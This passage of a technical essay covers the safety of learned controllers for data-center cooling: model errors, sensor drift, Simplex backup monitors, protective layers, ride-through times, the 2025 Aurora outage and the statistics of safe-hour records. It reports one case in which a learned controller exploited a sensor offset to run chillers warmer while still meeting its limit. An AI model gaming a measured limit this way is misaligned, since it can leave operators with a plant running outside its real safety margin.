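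A correct constraint can still fail if its constants and the sensor readings are in different units. Luo and colleagues found sensors with this mismatch. If a constraint caps water temperature at 45 °F but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes the check. No disturbance set covers this error, but a simple review of the data can catch it.

### Models in which the controls had no effect

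The old rules always took the same action in the same situation, so many settings hardly varied in the historical data. The first networks predicted those data well from the measurements without using the actions, which made them useless for choosing an action.

Feedback can cause the same problem even when the settings do vary. Suppose an engineer fits the toy room's records with

x[k+1] = x[k] − a·(x[k] − 2) − b·u[k] + w[k]

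where a represents heat that a warmer room loses through its walls, and b is the effect of one unit of cooling. The true values are a = 0 and b = 1. But the records come from a proportional controller that always applied u = 0.5·(x − 2), so the equation becomes

x[k+1] = x[k] − (a + 0.5b)·(x[k] − 2) + w[k]

Every pair with a + 0.5b = 0.5 fits equally well, including a = 0.5 and b = 0, a model in which cooling has no effect. With that model, a planner at x = 2.6 predicts that the room will fall to 2.3 for any u, so it chooses u = −1 to save energy. The real room reaches 3.6, or 27.6 °C. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the plant's parameters can be determined from data recorded without feedback but not from data recorded under feedback.

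*ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) tests how well models predict the effect of a control change by comparing pairs of simulated runs that differ only in the thermostat schedule. For heating in Chicago, a conventional model fitted to ordinary records forecast temperatures slightly better than Wang's own model, with a typical error of 0.76 °C against 0.82 °C. But its error in predicting the effect of a control change was 1.36 °C, against 0.75 °C for Wang's. For cooling in Phoenix, the conventional model predicted the right direction of the effect in only 1% of steps. Its ordinary forecasts were also poor there, so a routine accuracy check might have exposed the problem. In Chicago, the same check would have favored the conventional model, even though it was worse at predicting the effect of control.

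Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026), in *BuilDyn*, trained models of one simulated building on a year of data. The model trained on data from an ordinary feedback controller predicted the right direction of temperature change 76% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained on data from heating that deliberately ramped up and down. A general model trained on many buildings under normal control was right 54% of the time, close to chance. All of these tests started at midnight on one winter day, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

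The same fault appeared with real data from a hotel. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that made predictions by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records. For 26 of 45 cooling units, opening the valve further lowered energy use in the simulator, although the two rose together in the records. A policy trained in the simulator could have learned to open valves to save energy. The team first corrected the simulator and later replaced it with learning directly from the records. The controller has so far run only in "shadow mode", in which it logs recommendations that nobody carries out.

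Enlarging W, which could in principle cover a wrong estimate of the cooling's effect, does not work for the toy model with b = 0. That model fits the records perfectly, so judging by the leftover errors, a W of 0.3 seems to be enough. An engineer who made W large enough for every possible action would find no safe state, because cooling cannot counteract anything in that model. Set-membership estimation is more informative because it would show the engineer that b could be zero, and the next step would then be an experiment. Wang's model needs one to three days of deliberately varied control, though it also has the correct sign of the effect built into its equations.

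Luo and colleagues built tests for this fault. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting, and compared the predicted change with the one they expected from experts and carefully selected data. For example, running two chillers at a light load should use more energy than running one. They combined a few dozen such relationships into a single score, which was the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they used only 50 of the 176 available measurements and sometimes accepted less accurate forecasts.

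The model still did not capture some effects, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use. The team then trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. The random choices in step 4 helped, since 5% of a day's steps is about 14 small experiments. These tests can expose a model that misrepresents the plant, but they do not bound its error in untested situations.

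### Sensors that drift

When only one chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the common pipe should show nearly the same temperature. In the trials, the two readings drifted apart, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor. At one point, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's. The 45 °F limit applied to the pipe sensor, and the controller had learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit.

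Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements their controller found, which is fair if the pipe sensor was right. If the pipe sensor was instead reading 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setting produces water 2 °F above the limit until the model reflects the correction.

In the home heating and cooling trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the controllers measured the air returning to the equipment, while the thermostat that switched the equipment on and off used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment early, which gave the RL policy misleading data about the effects of its actions.

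Whether a wider margin can cover a sensor fault depends on the kind of fault. *A Multi-Gradient-Descent-Integrated Physics-Informed Autoencoder* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. The table shows each kind in the toy room, where the controller uses the least cooling its reading allows.

| Fault | Example | Can a margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Always reads 0.2 too low | Yes, with 0.2 added to each reading |
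| Lost precision | Wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction | Yes, with the same 0.2 |
| Drift | Reads 0.02 lower each week | For ten weeks with a margin of 0.2; the error passes 1.0 within a year |
| Complete failure | Stuck at x = 2.0 | No; the controller keeps choosing u = −0.7, and the room warms by 0.7 per step |

Missing readings can act like a stuck sensor when the controller fills the gap with earlier values, as the one in the chiller trials did for short gaps. If the toy room's last reading was 2.3 and the next one is missing, a controller that reuses the 2.3 applies u = −0.4 twice. With the worst disturbance, the room is at 3.0 after the first step and 3.7 after the second. A robust design would have to assume the temperature had risen as far as it could since the last reading.

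Feedback also makes a biased sensor hard to notice. Suppose a PID loop holds the toy room at x = 2.6 and its sensor starts to read 0.6 too low. The room settles at 3.2, but the loop brings the reading back to 2.6, so the temperature log looks normal. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, use software that learns from fault-free records to predict each temperature from the other measurements and gives a warning when the prediction and the reading disagree. On simulated air-handling equipment, it separated faulty from fault-free records almost perfectly. But the smallest bias they tried was 2 °C, far more than most operators would want to allow for, and the margin still has to cover errors too small to detect.

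Shen and colleagues compare a chiller's readings with its heat balance, since the heat it gives off must equal the heat it takes in plus the energy it uses. They tested this by adding artificial faults to three years of records from a data center in Guangzhou. The detection rate was about 20% higher than with simpler neural networks. But a heat balance can only check the sensors that appear in it. Chahine and Noura found that a heat balance for mixed outdoor and indoor air missed a bias in a sensor further downstream.

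Such cross-checks need overlapping sensors, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note. *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026), a developer's account of a climate-control system used in more than 30 greenhouses and indoor farms over seven years, describes two to four temperature sensors in a typical zone. The system uses their median to reduce the effect of a single drifting sensor. With three sensors, one bad reading cannot push the median outside the range of the two good ones. With two, the median is the average, so half of the error remains.

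A model that keeps learning can also learn a sensor's error. Ali and colleagues' forecaster updates every five minutes, and five checks limit how far any single bad reading can change it. Sensor drift consists of thousands of plausible readings that are all wrong in the same direction, so limiting the effect of each one does not limit their combined effect.

One recent simulation suggests that drift may matter less than this. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, compared a simple ventilation controller that used faulty carbon dioxide sensors with one that knew the true values. At eight times the normal drift, their decisions differed 7% of the time, but average air quality, energy use and comfort barely differed. Smoothing the readings made the decisions differ more often under normal conditions, 6.31% of the time instead of 2.59%. But the ventilation in this simulation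 was weak, so wrong decisions could do little harm. Carbon dioxide was above the threshold 41% of the time even when the controller knew the true values, compared with 48% with no control. The results are also monthly averages, which are a poor guide to the worst hour.

### Equipment that ages and buildings that change

Scale, dirt and corrosion build up in a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and reduce its capacity and efficiency. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once. During the trials, engineers also changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times. Each of these changes makes the earlier model slightly or very inaccurate.

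A larger disturbance set can cover some gradual fouling. Suppose fouling cuts the effect of one unit of cooling in the toy room from 1 degree to 0.8. At x = 3, the usual u = 0.3 removes only 0.24 degrees, and the room can reach 3.06. Since u is never larger than 1, the error in predicted cooling is at most 0.2, so the engineer can widen W from 0.3 to 0.5. The controller then applies u = 0.5 at x = 3, which removes 0.4 degrees and keeps the room within its limit. However, the controller can now plan for a room no warmer than 2.5, compared with 2.7 before. If the effect falls to 0.25, even full cooling cannot offset a disturbance of 0.3, so widening W further does not help. The guarantee therefore depends on someone cleaning the chiller before its cooling effect falls below 0.8.

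Changes in a building, like aging equipment, can make a learned model inaccurate. In the real-building experiment in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new source of indoor heat made the model overestimate the temperature. The controller therefore kept cooling when the room was still below its upper limit. This wasted energy but was safe, whereas an underestimate of the same size would have let the room overheat. The team corrected the error by retraining the model on newer data.

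Some policies still work without retraining when the system differs from the model. In simulations of worse-insulated buildings, the heating policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) kept rooms comfortable but used more energy in every case. A policy can compensate this way only while the equipment has spare capacity.

Operators can also monitor whether a model still fits. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) does this for a simulated district-heating network with a control chart, which compares the model's recent errors with its errors when it was new. The alarm threshold lets 99.73% of normal tests pass, so an operator who tests daily would get about one false alarm a year. The chart detects a change only after it has affected the predictions, so the safety margin has to be sufficient until someone responds.

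Frequent retraining can hide changes in equipment that an operator needs to see. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* proposes continually recalibrating a digital twin to follow aging components. Both methods keep predictions accurate, but if a model follows a slowly fouling chiller closely enough, its errors may never grow large enough to cause an alarm. An operator can avoid this by also comparing the plant with a model saved from when the chiller was clean.

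## Backup controllers and independent shutdown systems

Engineers can also use a learned controller without proving it safe, provided that a simpler backup can return the plant to a safe state. The learned controller then acts only while the backup can still do this. A missing constraint or a wrong model may cause the learned controller to make errors, but a backup that doesn't rely on the same constraints or model can keep working.

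### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a program can sort a list with a fast, complicated routine, then check that the output has the same items in the right order. If it doesn't, the program runs a slow routine with a proof of correctness. A bug in the fast routine can then slow the program but never produces a wrong list.

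A physical plant is harder to protect because a monitor can't undo an action and try another. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The designer has to write a new switching rule for each system, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the key challenge.

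In the toy room, the backup can be the proportional controller with its set point at 2, which keeps the temperature within the limit from any start up to 3. If the monitor measures only the temperature, it has to switch to the backup whenever the reading is above 1.7, or 25.7 °C, because the learned controller could choose u = −1 just as the worst disturbance arrives, which would warm the room by 1.3 in one step. If the monitor also receives the proposed action, it needs to switch only when x − u + 0.3 is above 3, so the learned controller can use the whole range up to 27 °C. The safety filter uses the same test but adjusts only the one action, while Simplex hands the whole plant to the backup.

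*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the backup then stays in control forever. A false alarm would end the energy savings until a person intervened. The paper's design can return control to a neural network and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. This works only if the backup can bring the system to the threshold for returning control. In the toy room, a backup with its set point at 2 would keep the temperature above 1.7, so a monitor that measures only the temperature would never return control.

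Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. The paper's example of a backup is the fixed roll-and-pull maneuver in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. They prove that the architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

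In cooling plants, the backup is usually the existing PID loops and hand-written rules, as in Google's system. Operators trust these because they have worked for years, but mostly within a narrow, cautious range of conditions. If a learned controller saves energy by operating outside that range, the backup may have to take over in a state it has never handled.

Even so, Simplex has become more attractive as learned components have grown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to protect the system while it runs, because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

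### The layers of an industrial plant

Factories and chemical plants usually have several protective layers:

- Local control consists of ordinary feedback loops close to the equipment. They can keep running when a learned controller higher up stops sending set points.
- Alarms tell an operator that a reading is abnormal and rely on that person to act.
- Hardware interlocks act without waiting for an operator. For example, a flow switch stops a chiller when water no longer moves through it, because still water could freeze and burst the tubes.
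- A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches. Its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit.

A safety system can usually bring a distillation column to a safe state by shutting off the steam and letting the column cool. A server room has no safe state while the servers are running. Many interlocks in a cooling plant protect the cooling equipment, and when they stop a chiller, the servers lose cooling. A safety shutdown for the room means switching off the servers, which protects them but ends the service.

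The case for relying on such layers instead of a proof depends on four conditions:

- The monitor detects the fault in time.
- At handover, the plant is in a state from which the backup can recover.
- The equipment that the backup needs still works.
- The layers do not share a cause of failure.

### Detecting a fault in time

For a loss of cooling, the time available is the ride-through time. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, define it as the time from losing some or all of the cooling until the loss interrupts computing, calculated for the worst case. A heat balance gives a first estimate. Right after cooling stops, the temperature rises at a rate of

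dT/dt ≈ P / C

where P is the heat output and C is the heat needed to warm the equipment by one degree. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies this to a 5-kilowatt computing module that weighs 25 kg. With 500 joules per kilogram and degree, C is 12,500 joules per degree, so the module warms by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper concerns data centers in space, but the same balance holds on the ground. A room that runs warmer to save energy starts with a smaller margin.

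Several groups have produced figures for real or simulated equipment. Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues switched off the fan of a cooling unit that served 242 air-cooled servers. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder simulated an air-cooled room with no cooling. Mission Critical reports a study of power outages by Opengate Data Systems. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia stopped both pumps of a liquid-cooled rack and timed how long the processors took to start throttling, or slowing down to protect themselves. The equipment maker Vertiv gives a much shorter time for today's high-power chips.

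| Cooling and load | Failure | Ride-through | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 88 kW in 16 cabinets | Cooling unit's fan | 44 minutes or more until air at the servers reached 32 °C | Measured by Tradat and colleagues |
| Air, 400 kW room | All cooling | About 5 minutes until the whole room was too hot | Simulated by Lin and colleagues |
| Air, 5 kW per cabinet | Power outage | Under 3 minutes | Mission Critical |
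| Air, 10 kW per cabinet | Power outage | Under 1 minute | Mission Critical |
| Liquid, 160 W processor, full load | Both pumps | 23 seconds with coolant at 45 °C, 34 seconds at 20 °C | Measured by Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Liquid, same processor, idle | Both pumps | About 5 minutes with coolant at 45 °C | Measured by Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Liquid, high-power chip | Pumps | Under 1 second | Claimed by Vertiv |

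Power per cabinet does not alone determine how long servers can run after a cooling failure. The cabinets that Tradat and colleagues tested averaged 5.5 kW, close to the power of those that shut down within three minutes in the Opengate study, but the servers' own fans kept pulling air through the stopped cooling unit and from the cold space under the floor. The time also varies among liquid-cooled designs. Davis and Bizo note that a large tank of coolant can extend it, as can a fluid that boils at the chip and carries heat away without a pump.

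A controller that acts every five minutes is too slow for the liquid-cooled processor at full load. If the pumps stop at a random moment, the next control step has only about an 8% chance of coming within 23 seconds. An operator could hardly read an alarm and act that fast either. Air-cooled rooms often allow more time, but Lin and colleagues estimate that without cooling the air could easily warm by 5 °C per minute or more. At that rate, it would be 25 °C warmer after one control cycle.

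Protection has to be built into the hardware to act in time. Throttling reduces heat immediately, but Alkharabsheh and colleagues found that it leaves a server practically useless for computing. Vertiv adds that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection. The orbital study concludes that hardware has to cut the power within seconds, because moving the computing work elsewhere takes too long.

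ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* (2025), a call for research from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says nobody has published acceptable rates of temperature rise for such failures. The 160-watt processors in the Alkharabsheh experiment use little power by current standards, and ASHRAE wants tests of chips up to 1,000 watts. It thinks backup systems built for air-cooled data centers will probably fail to protect liquid-cooled ones.

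A monitor needs the right sensor even when there is plenty of time. When Tradat and colleagues stopped the fan, a separate sensor at the inlet of one Dell server took 40 minutes to reach 27 °C, while the server's built-in inlet sensor took 6 minutes because it was reading warm air that recirculated inside the server. Besides triggering an early alarm, the built-in sensor made opening the doors of the cold aisle look like a remedy, because it read lower temperatures with the doors open. The server's processors actually ran hotter with them open. For another server model, opening the doors cut the ride-through time from 44 minutes to 26.

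Waiting for a second abnormal reading to avoid false alarms also delays the backup. In the toy room, the learned controller could then warm the room by 1.3 twice before the backup took over. The threshold for the monitor that measures only the temperature would have to drop from 1.7 to 0.4.

### A state from which the backup can recover

A plant can pass the point of recovery before the backup starts, as chillers in Sydney have shown. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, explains that after a cooling failure, the returning water can become so hot that it causes excessive pressure in a restarted chiller, which then shuts down again, sometimes within minutes. This can happen even if the controller gave the right command and the chiller was in perfect order before the failure.

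The backup controller's memory can also be in a bad state. Suppose the backup in the toy room is a PID loop without the derivative term, with its set point at 2, kp = 0.5 and ki = 0.1 per step. It keeps running in the background while the learned controller holds the room at x = 1.5 for 100 minutes, and over those 20 steps its errors add up to −10. If the backup takes over at x = 2.8, the proportional term contributes 0.4 and the integral term, which now includes the new error of 0.8, contributes −0.92. The backup applies u = −0.52, and the room warms to 3.32 with no disturbance. Testing the backup on its own would not reveal this problem, which an engineer can prevent by resetting the integral at handover.

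### Equipment that still works

A backup controller can replace a bad control decision, but it cannot run a pump that has no power. According to ASHRAE, data centers typically do not connect chillers, pumps and other cooling equipment to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries that keep the servers running through a power failure. The servers therefore keep producing heat before the generators restore power to the cooling equipment. A voltage dip of only 10 to 15% can stop pumps and fans, and temperatures can then rise by 10 °C in under 30 seconds, according to a Vertiv brief on cooling equipment.

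Lin and colleagues simulated a full power outage in another 400-kilowatt room. The generator started after one minute and powered the fans and pumps, but the chiller took 12 minutes to restart, which no controller could have shortened. The air remained too warm until about 17 minutes after the outage.

Stored cold water can cover such a gap. Over 12 minutes, 400 kilowatts of servers produce 288 megajoules of heat. Water that warms by 8.3 °C, the usual rise in that simulated plant, absorbs about 35 kilojoules per kilogram, so roughly 8 cubic meters would absorb the heat. The pumps and fans need power throughout, and a real tank would need to be larger because warm and cold water mix. In models of a total power failure, Wild also found that storage helped most, while UPS power for pumps and fans delayed the temperature rise. In a live test, modeled and measured water temperatures in the storage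 tanks differed by no more than 0.2 °C.

### Causes that the layers share

Multiple layers of protection reduce risk much more when they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once a year, the response to an alarm fails one time in 10, and an interlock fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail about once in 1,000 years. If both layers also rely on the same sensor, and it is wrong one time in 100, both fail about once in 91 years. A third layer that used the same sensor would barely lower this rate.

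A safety layer should not depend on the network that carries the learned controller's commands, because a single fault or intrusion on that network could both deliver a dangerous command and block the safety layer's response.

Liquid cooling makes this separation harder to maintain, because a leak can require action on servers, electrical circuits and valves at once. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that connects these systems and responds automatically based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. This software can contain a leak faster than separate teams could, but only if the systems can still communicate. An operator can use it and still keep a simple cutoff on separate wiring.

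The cutoff can also trip by mistake and stop healthy servers. Designers often use three sensors and require two to agree, which guards against a single bad reading but not against a calibration error that affects all three.

### The Aurora cooling failure

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. CyrusOne, which owns the site, said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). They had also switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before without following protocol, according to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025). Nothing reported links the failure to a learned controller.

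*'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the site's cooling as N+2, meaning it had two more units than the load required. The site never lost power, but temperatures inside rose above 38 °C despite cold weather outside. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and led several chillers to fail.

A better temperature controller would probably have made little difference, because a learned policy, a robust MPC planner and a PID backup would all have sent commands to the same towers and chillers. Even a disturbance set that covered the coldest night and the heaviest server load would not have included towers that staff had prepared incorrectly.

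Early warning did not prevent the outage either. CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME issued its first halt notice more than 16 hours later, at 9:41 p.m. Eastern, according to Fortune (2025). That was ample time by ride-through standards, but the people on site did not restore cooling before the notice.

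An interlock that blocked the change of mode until every step of the procedure was complete might have helped at the start. Carrier Management says that the roughly two-decade-old site did not automate critical functions, and cites industry executives who blame the lack of automatic systems that can override human lapses. This diagnosis is plausible, but somebody would have had to foresee the mistake and install sensors to detect it.

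Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) observes that spare chillers offer limited protection when a failure starts in shared controls, pipes, power feeds or procedures. Cooling independent of the affected towers would have helped more. During the outage, CyrusOne brought in temporary equipment while several chillers ran at limited capacity, according to TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*. Insurance Journal reports that CyrusOne later added permanent backup capacity.

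Switching off servers would have protected them and reduced the heat, but an exchange needs its servers running for trading to continue. Other operators can shed part of their load, as CoreWeave did when it powered down some of its servers during a cooling problem on November 20, 2026 (outages.live, *CoreWeave*, 2026).

CME's backup site near New York, which shared neither the towers nor the staff in Aurora, could have kept trading going. CME decided not to move because the information it had pointed to a brief outage. The backup site was physically independent, but the decision to use it depended on a forecast about the failed site. CME could have set a deadline in advance, such as starting the move if the cooling had not recovered within an hour. That rule would also have triggered some unnecessary moves, and Carrier Management describes the recovery plan as complex, so an exchange has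 reason to hesitate.

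## What safe hours, simulations and standards can establish

An operator with a learned controller and a backup still has to judge how often the two will fail. The evidence usually comes from a period of safe running and tests in simulation, and less often from a mathematical proof.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller breaks its temperature limit λ times per hour on average, the hours are independent, and conditions do not change. The chance of T hours without a violation is then

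P(no violation in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If the violation rate λ were above 3/T, the chance of seeing no violations over time T would be less than 5%, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on λ is therefore 3/T.

Zhan and colleagues reported 2,000 hours without a violation, which gives an upper limit of 3/2,000 per hour, or about 13 violations a year. The true rate may be much lower, but 2,000 hours alone are too few to establish that. In their main comparison, the policy controlled every cooling unit for about 79 hours. Those hours alone give an upper limit of about 330 violations a year.

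IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that works continuously, each level caps the rate of dangerous failures. The table shows how long one plant would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each cap with 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
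| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

A single failure during the test would raise the requirement for SIL 1 to about 474,000 hours.

Two papers on life-critical software made this argument in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

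Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who started with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 2,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 2,000 and a 19% chance of a clean year. A person who started with a favorable opinion will be more confident, but nearly all the confidence in a claim about rare failures has to come from something other than the trial. For example, if an engineer already trusts the controller as much as if it had run for 100,000 clean hours, the trial raises the engineer's median estimate of the time to the first failure from 100,000 hours to 102,000.

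### Why real hours prove less

The hours in a trial are rarely independent. Hours on the same day share the same weather and a similar load, so a controller that fails at noon may well fail again at one o'clock. If whole days are either good or bad, 2,000 hours amount to only 83 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from about 13 bad hours a year to about 13 bad days.

Conditions also change. A record from October to May contains no summer afternoons, so it gives no upper bound on the violation rate during them. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, whose measured reliability holds only for the environment in which it was measured.

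A learned controller can change during the trial. According to Littlewood and Strigini, only another long run of a repaired program can give confidence that the repair introduced no new fault. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day. Treating each day's version as a new controller, with a record of at most 24 hours, is too strict because successive versions share most of their data and the same checks, but adding up the hours of all the versions is too generous.

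An operator with many sites can collect hours faster. A hundred plants would reach 300,000 hours in about four months, if they were alike. A vendor's past success gives only limited assurance about the next installation. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone who has no prior opinion of a method and has seen it succeed n times out of n. That person should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten trouble-free installations, the probability of success for the eleventh is 92%, assuming that the eleventh plant resembles the others.

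Fixing each fault as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A trial would almost certainly miss any one of them, but a program with a thousand such faults would fail about once every five years.

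### Simulated hours

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument. A system that makes few decisions per hour needs fewer tests, and if each test runs much faster than real time, the total testing time can become practical. They set this case aside because flight controls take about ten inputs per second, but it fits a cooling controller that acts every five minutes well. Such a controller makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours, and at a tenth of a second per simulated step, one computer would finish in about four days. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer can take longer than producing it, but here the check only compares a temperature with a limit.

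Simulation lets an operator test a controller's response to a chiller failure or a stuck sensor a thousand times without risking any servers. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the simulator leaves out the cause of a future failure, more hours of simulation will not reduce that chance.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* uses a digital twin to screen policies before use. The researchers trained many policies in the twin and discarded those that learned poorly, used too much energy or broke the temperature or humidity limits. The best policy saved energy in the twin by supplying colder water, which increased the chillers' power use but reduced the pumps' by more.

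The paper's argument that results in the twin carry over to the plant uses a bound from an earlier offline RL method. Leaving aside errors in the starting state, a policy's true total reward is at least

(total reward in a cautious version of the twin) − 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest reward in one step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The twin's error, α, is the largest difference between its probabilities for the next state and the real ones, over every situation and action. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19,800 × R × α. The total reward cannot exceed 100 × R, so the bound is useless unless α is well below 1%. A twin that predicts a single exact temperature and is wrong by a hundredth of a degree has an α of 1, the largest possible value. Even with a small α, the bound would limit only the loss of reward, not the temperature of the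 hottest aisle.

The paper correctly concludes that the gap disappears as the twin becomes an exact copy of the plant. An operator therefore has a reason to keep improving the twin, but can't tell from this result when it is good enough.

Screening is weakest when the policy was trained on the same twin that is used to screen it. If the twin overstates a chiller's capacity on hot days, the policy can learn to rely on that extra capacity and will then pass screening. A second twin built by another team would catch some of these errors, but probably not all, because Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For a cooling plant, those are likely to be the hottest and busiest hours.

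### Shadow operation and staged release

A policy that passes its simulations can next run in shadow mode, as Ali and colleagues' hotel controller did, logging the actions it would take while the old controller runs the plant. This can expose mismatched units, missing readings and late outputs at no risk to the equipment, and experts can check the log for strange actions.

The log cannrecord what those choices would have done. In the toy room, the ordinary feedback loop with its set point at x = 2 keeps the temperature between 1.4 and 2.6. If a learned policy would save energy by running the room near 2.7, shadow mode never records how it behaves at 2.9, where a mistake matters most. A year in shadow mode therefore provides no direct evidence about the policy's violation rate.

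To get that evidence, the operator has to give the policy some real control, but can limit the possible harm by doing so in stages, as the data center's operator did for Zhan and colleagues. Littlewood and Strigini list small steps between successive designs among the usual ways engineers build trust. But the count of safe hours largely starts again at each stage, because two thousand hours in which PID loops ran most of the units are weak evidence about a policy that runs all of them.

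Experts can review a policy more thoroughly if they can read it. *LC-Opt* trains policies in a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, then converts a trained network into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that an engineer can check against the limits. The tree only approximates the network, so this check protects the plant only if the tree controls the equipment. *LC-Opt* also trains a language model to imitate the policy and explain its actions. This may help operators notice odd behavior, but a plausible explanation is not evidence that the action was safe.

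### Proofs and "guaranteed safe AI"

A proof doesn't depend on counting safe hours, because it covers every allowed sequence of disturbances. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should provide such proofs. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

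The toy room has a small version of all three. Its equation and disturbance set are the world model, x ≤ 3 is the specification, and the one-step check that u ≥ x − 2.7 serves as the verifier. The proposal extends this kind of guarantee from single plants to AI systems that act in much larger and less orderly settings.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. The programme, which is still at the research stage, funds mathematical languages for world models, tools for checking proofs, and applications to systems such as electricity networks.

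Critics object that a proof covers only the model. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection about software three decades before the proposal. They noted that people and proof-writing programs make mistakes, but expected better techniques to greatly reduce them. The more fundamental problem, in their view, was that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may differ.

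They add that other engineers use margins to guard against such differences. A bridge designer who is unsure of the load can use thicker steel. Margins rarely work for software, where a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. They help with some problems in a cooling plant, where a wider disturbance set can cover a slightly weak chiller but not a missing rule or a program that sends the wrong command.

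Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reasonably reply that a world model can include many possible plants instead of one best guess, that experts can inspect it, and that a monitor can hand control to a backup when measurements contradict it. These measures make a wrong model less dangerous, but they still leave cases in which the measurements look normal until the failure.

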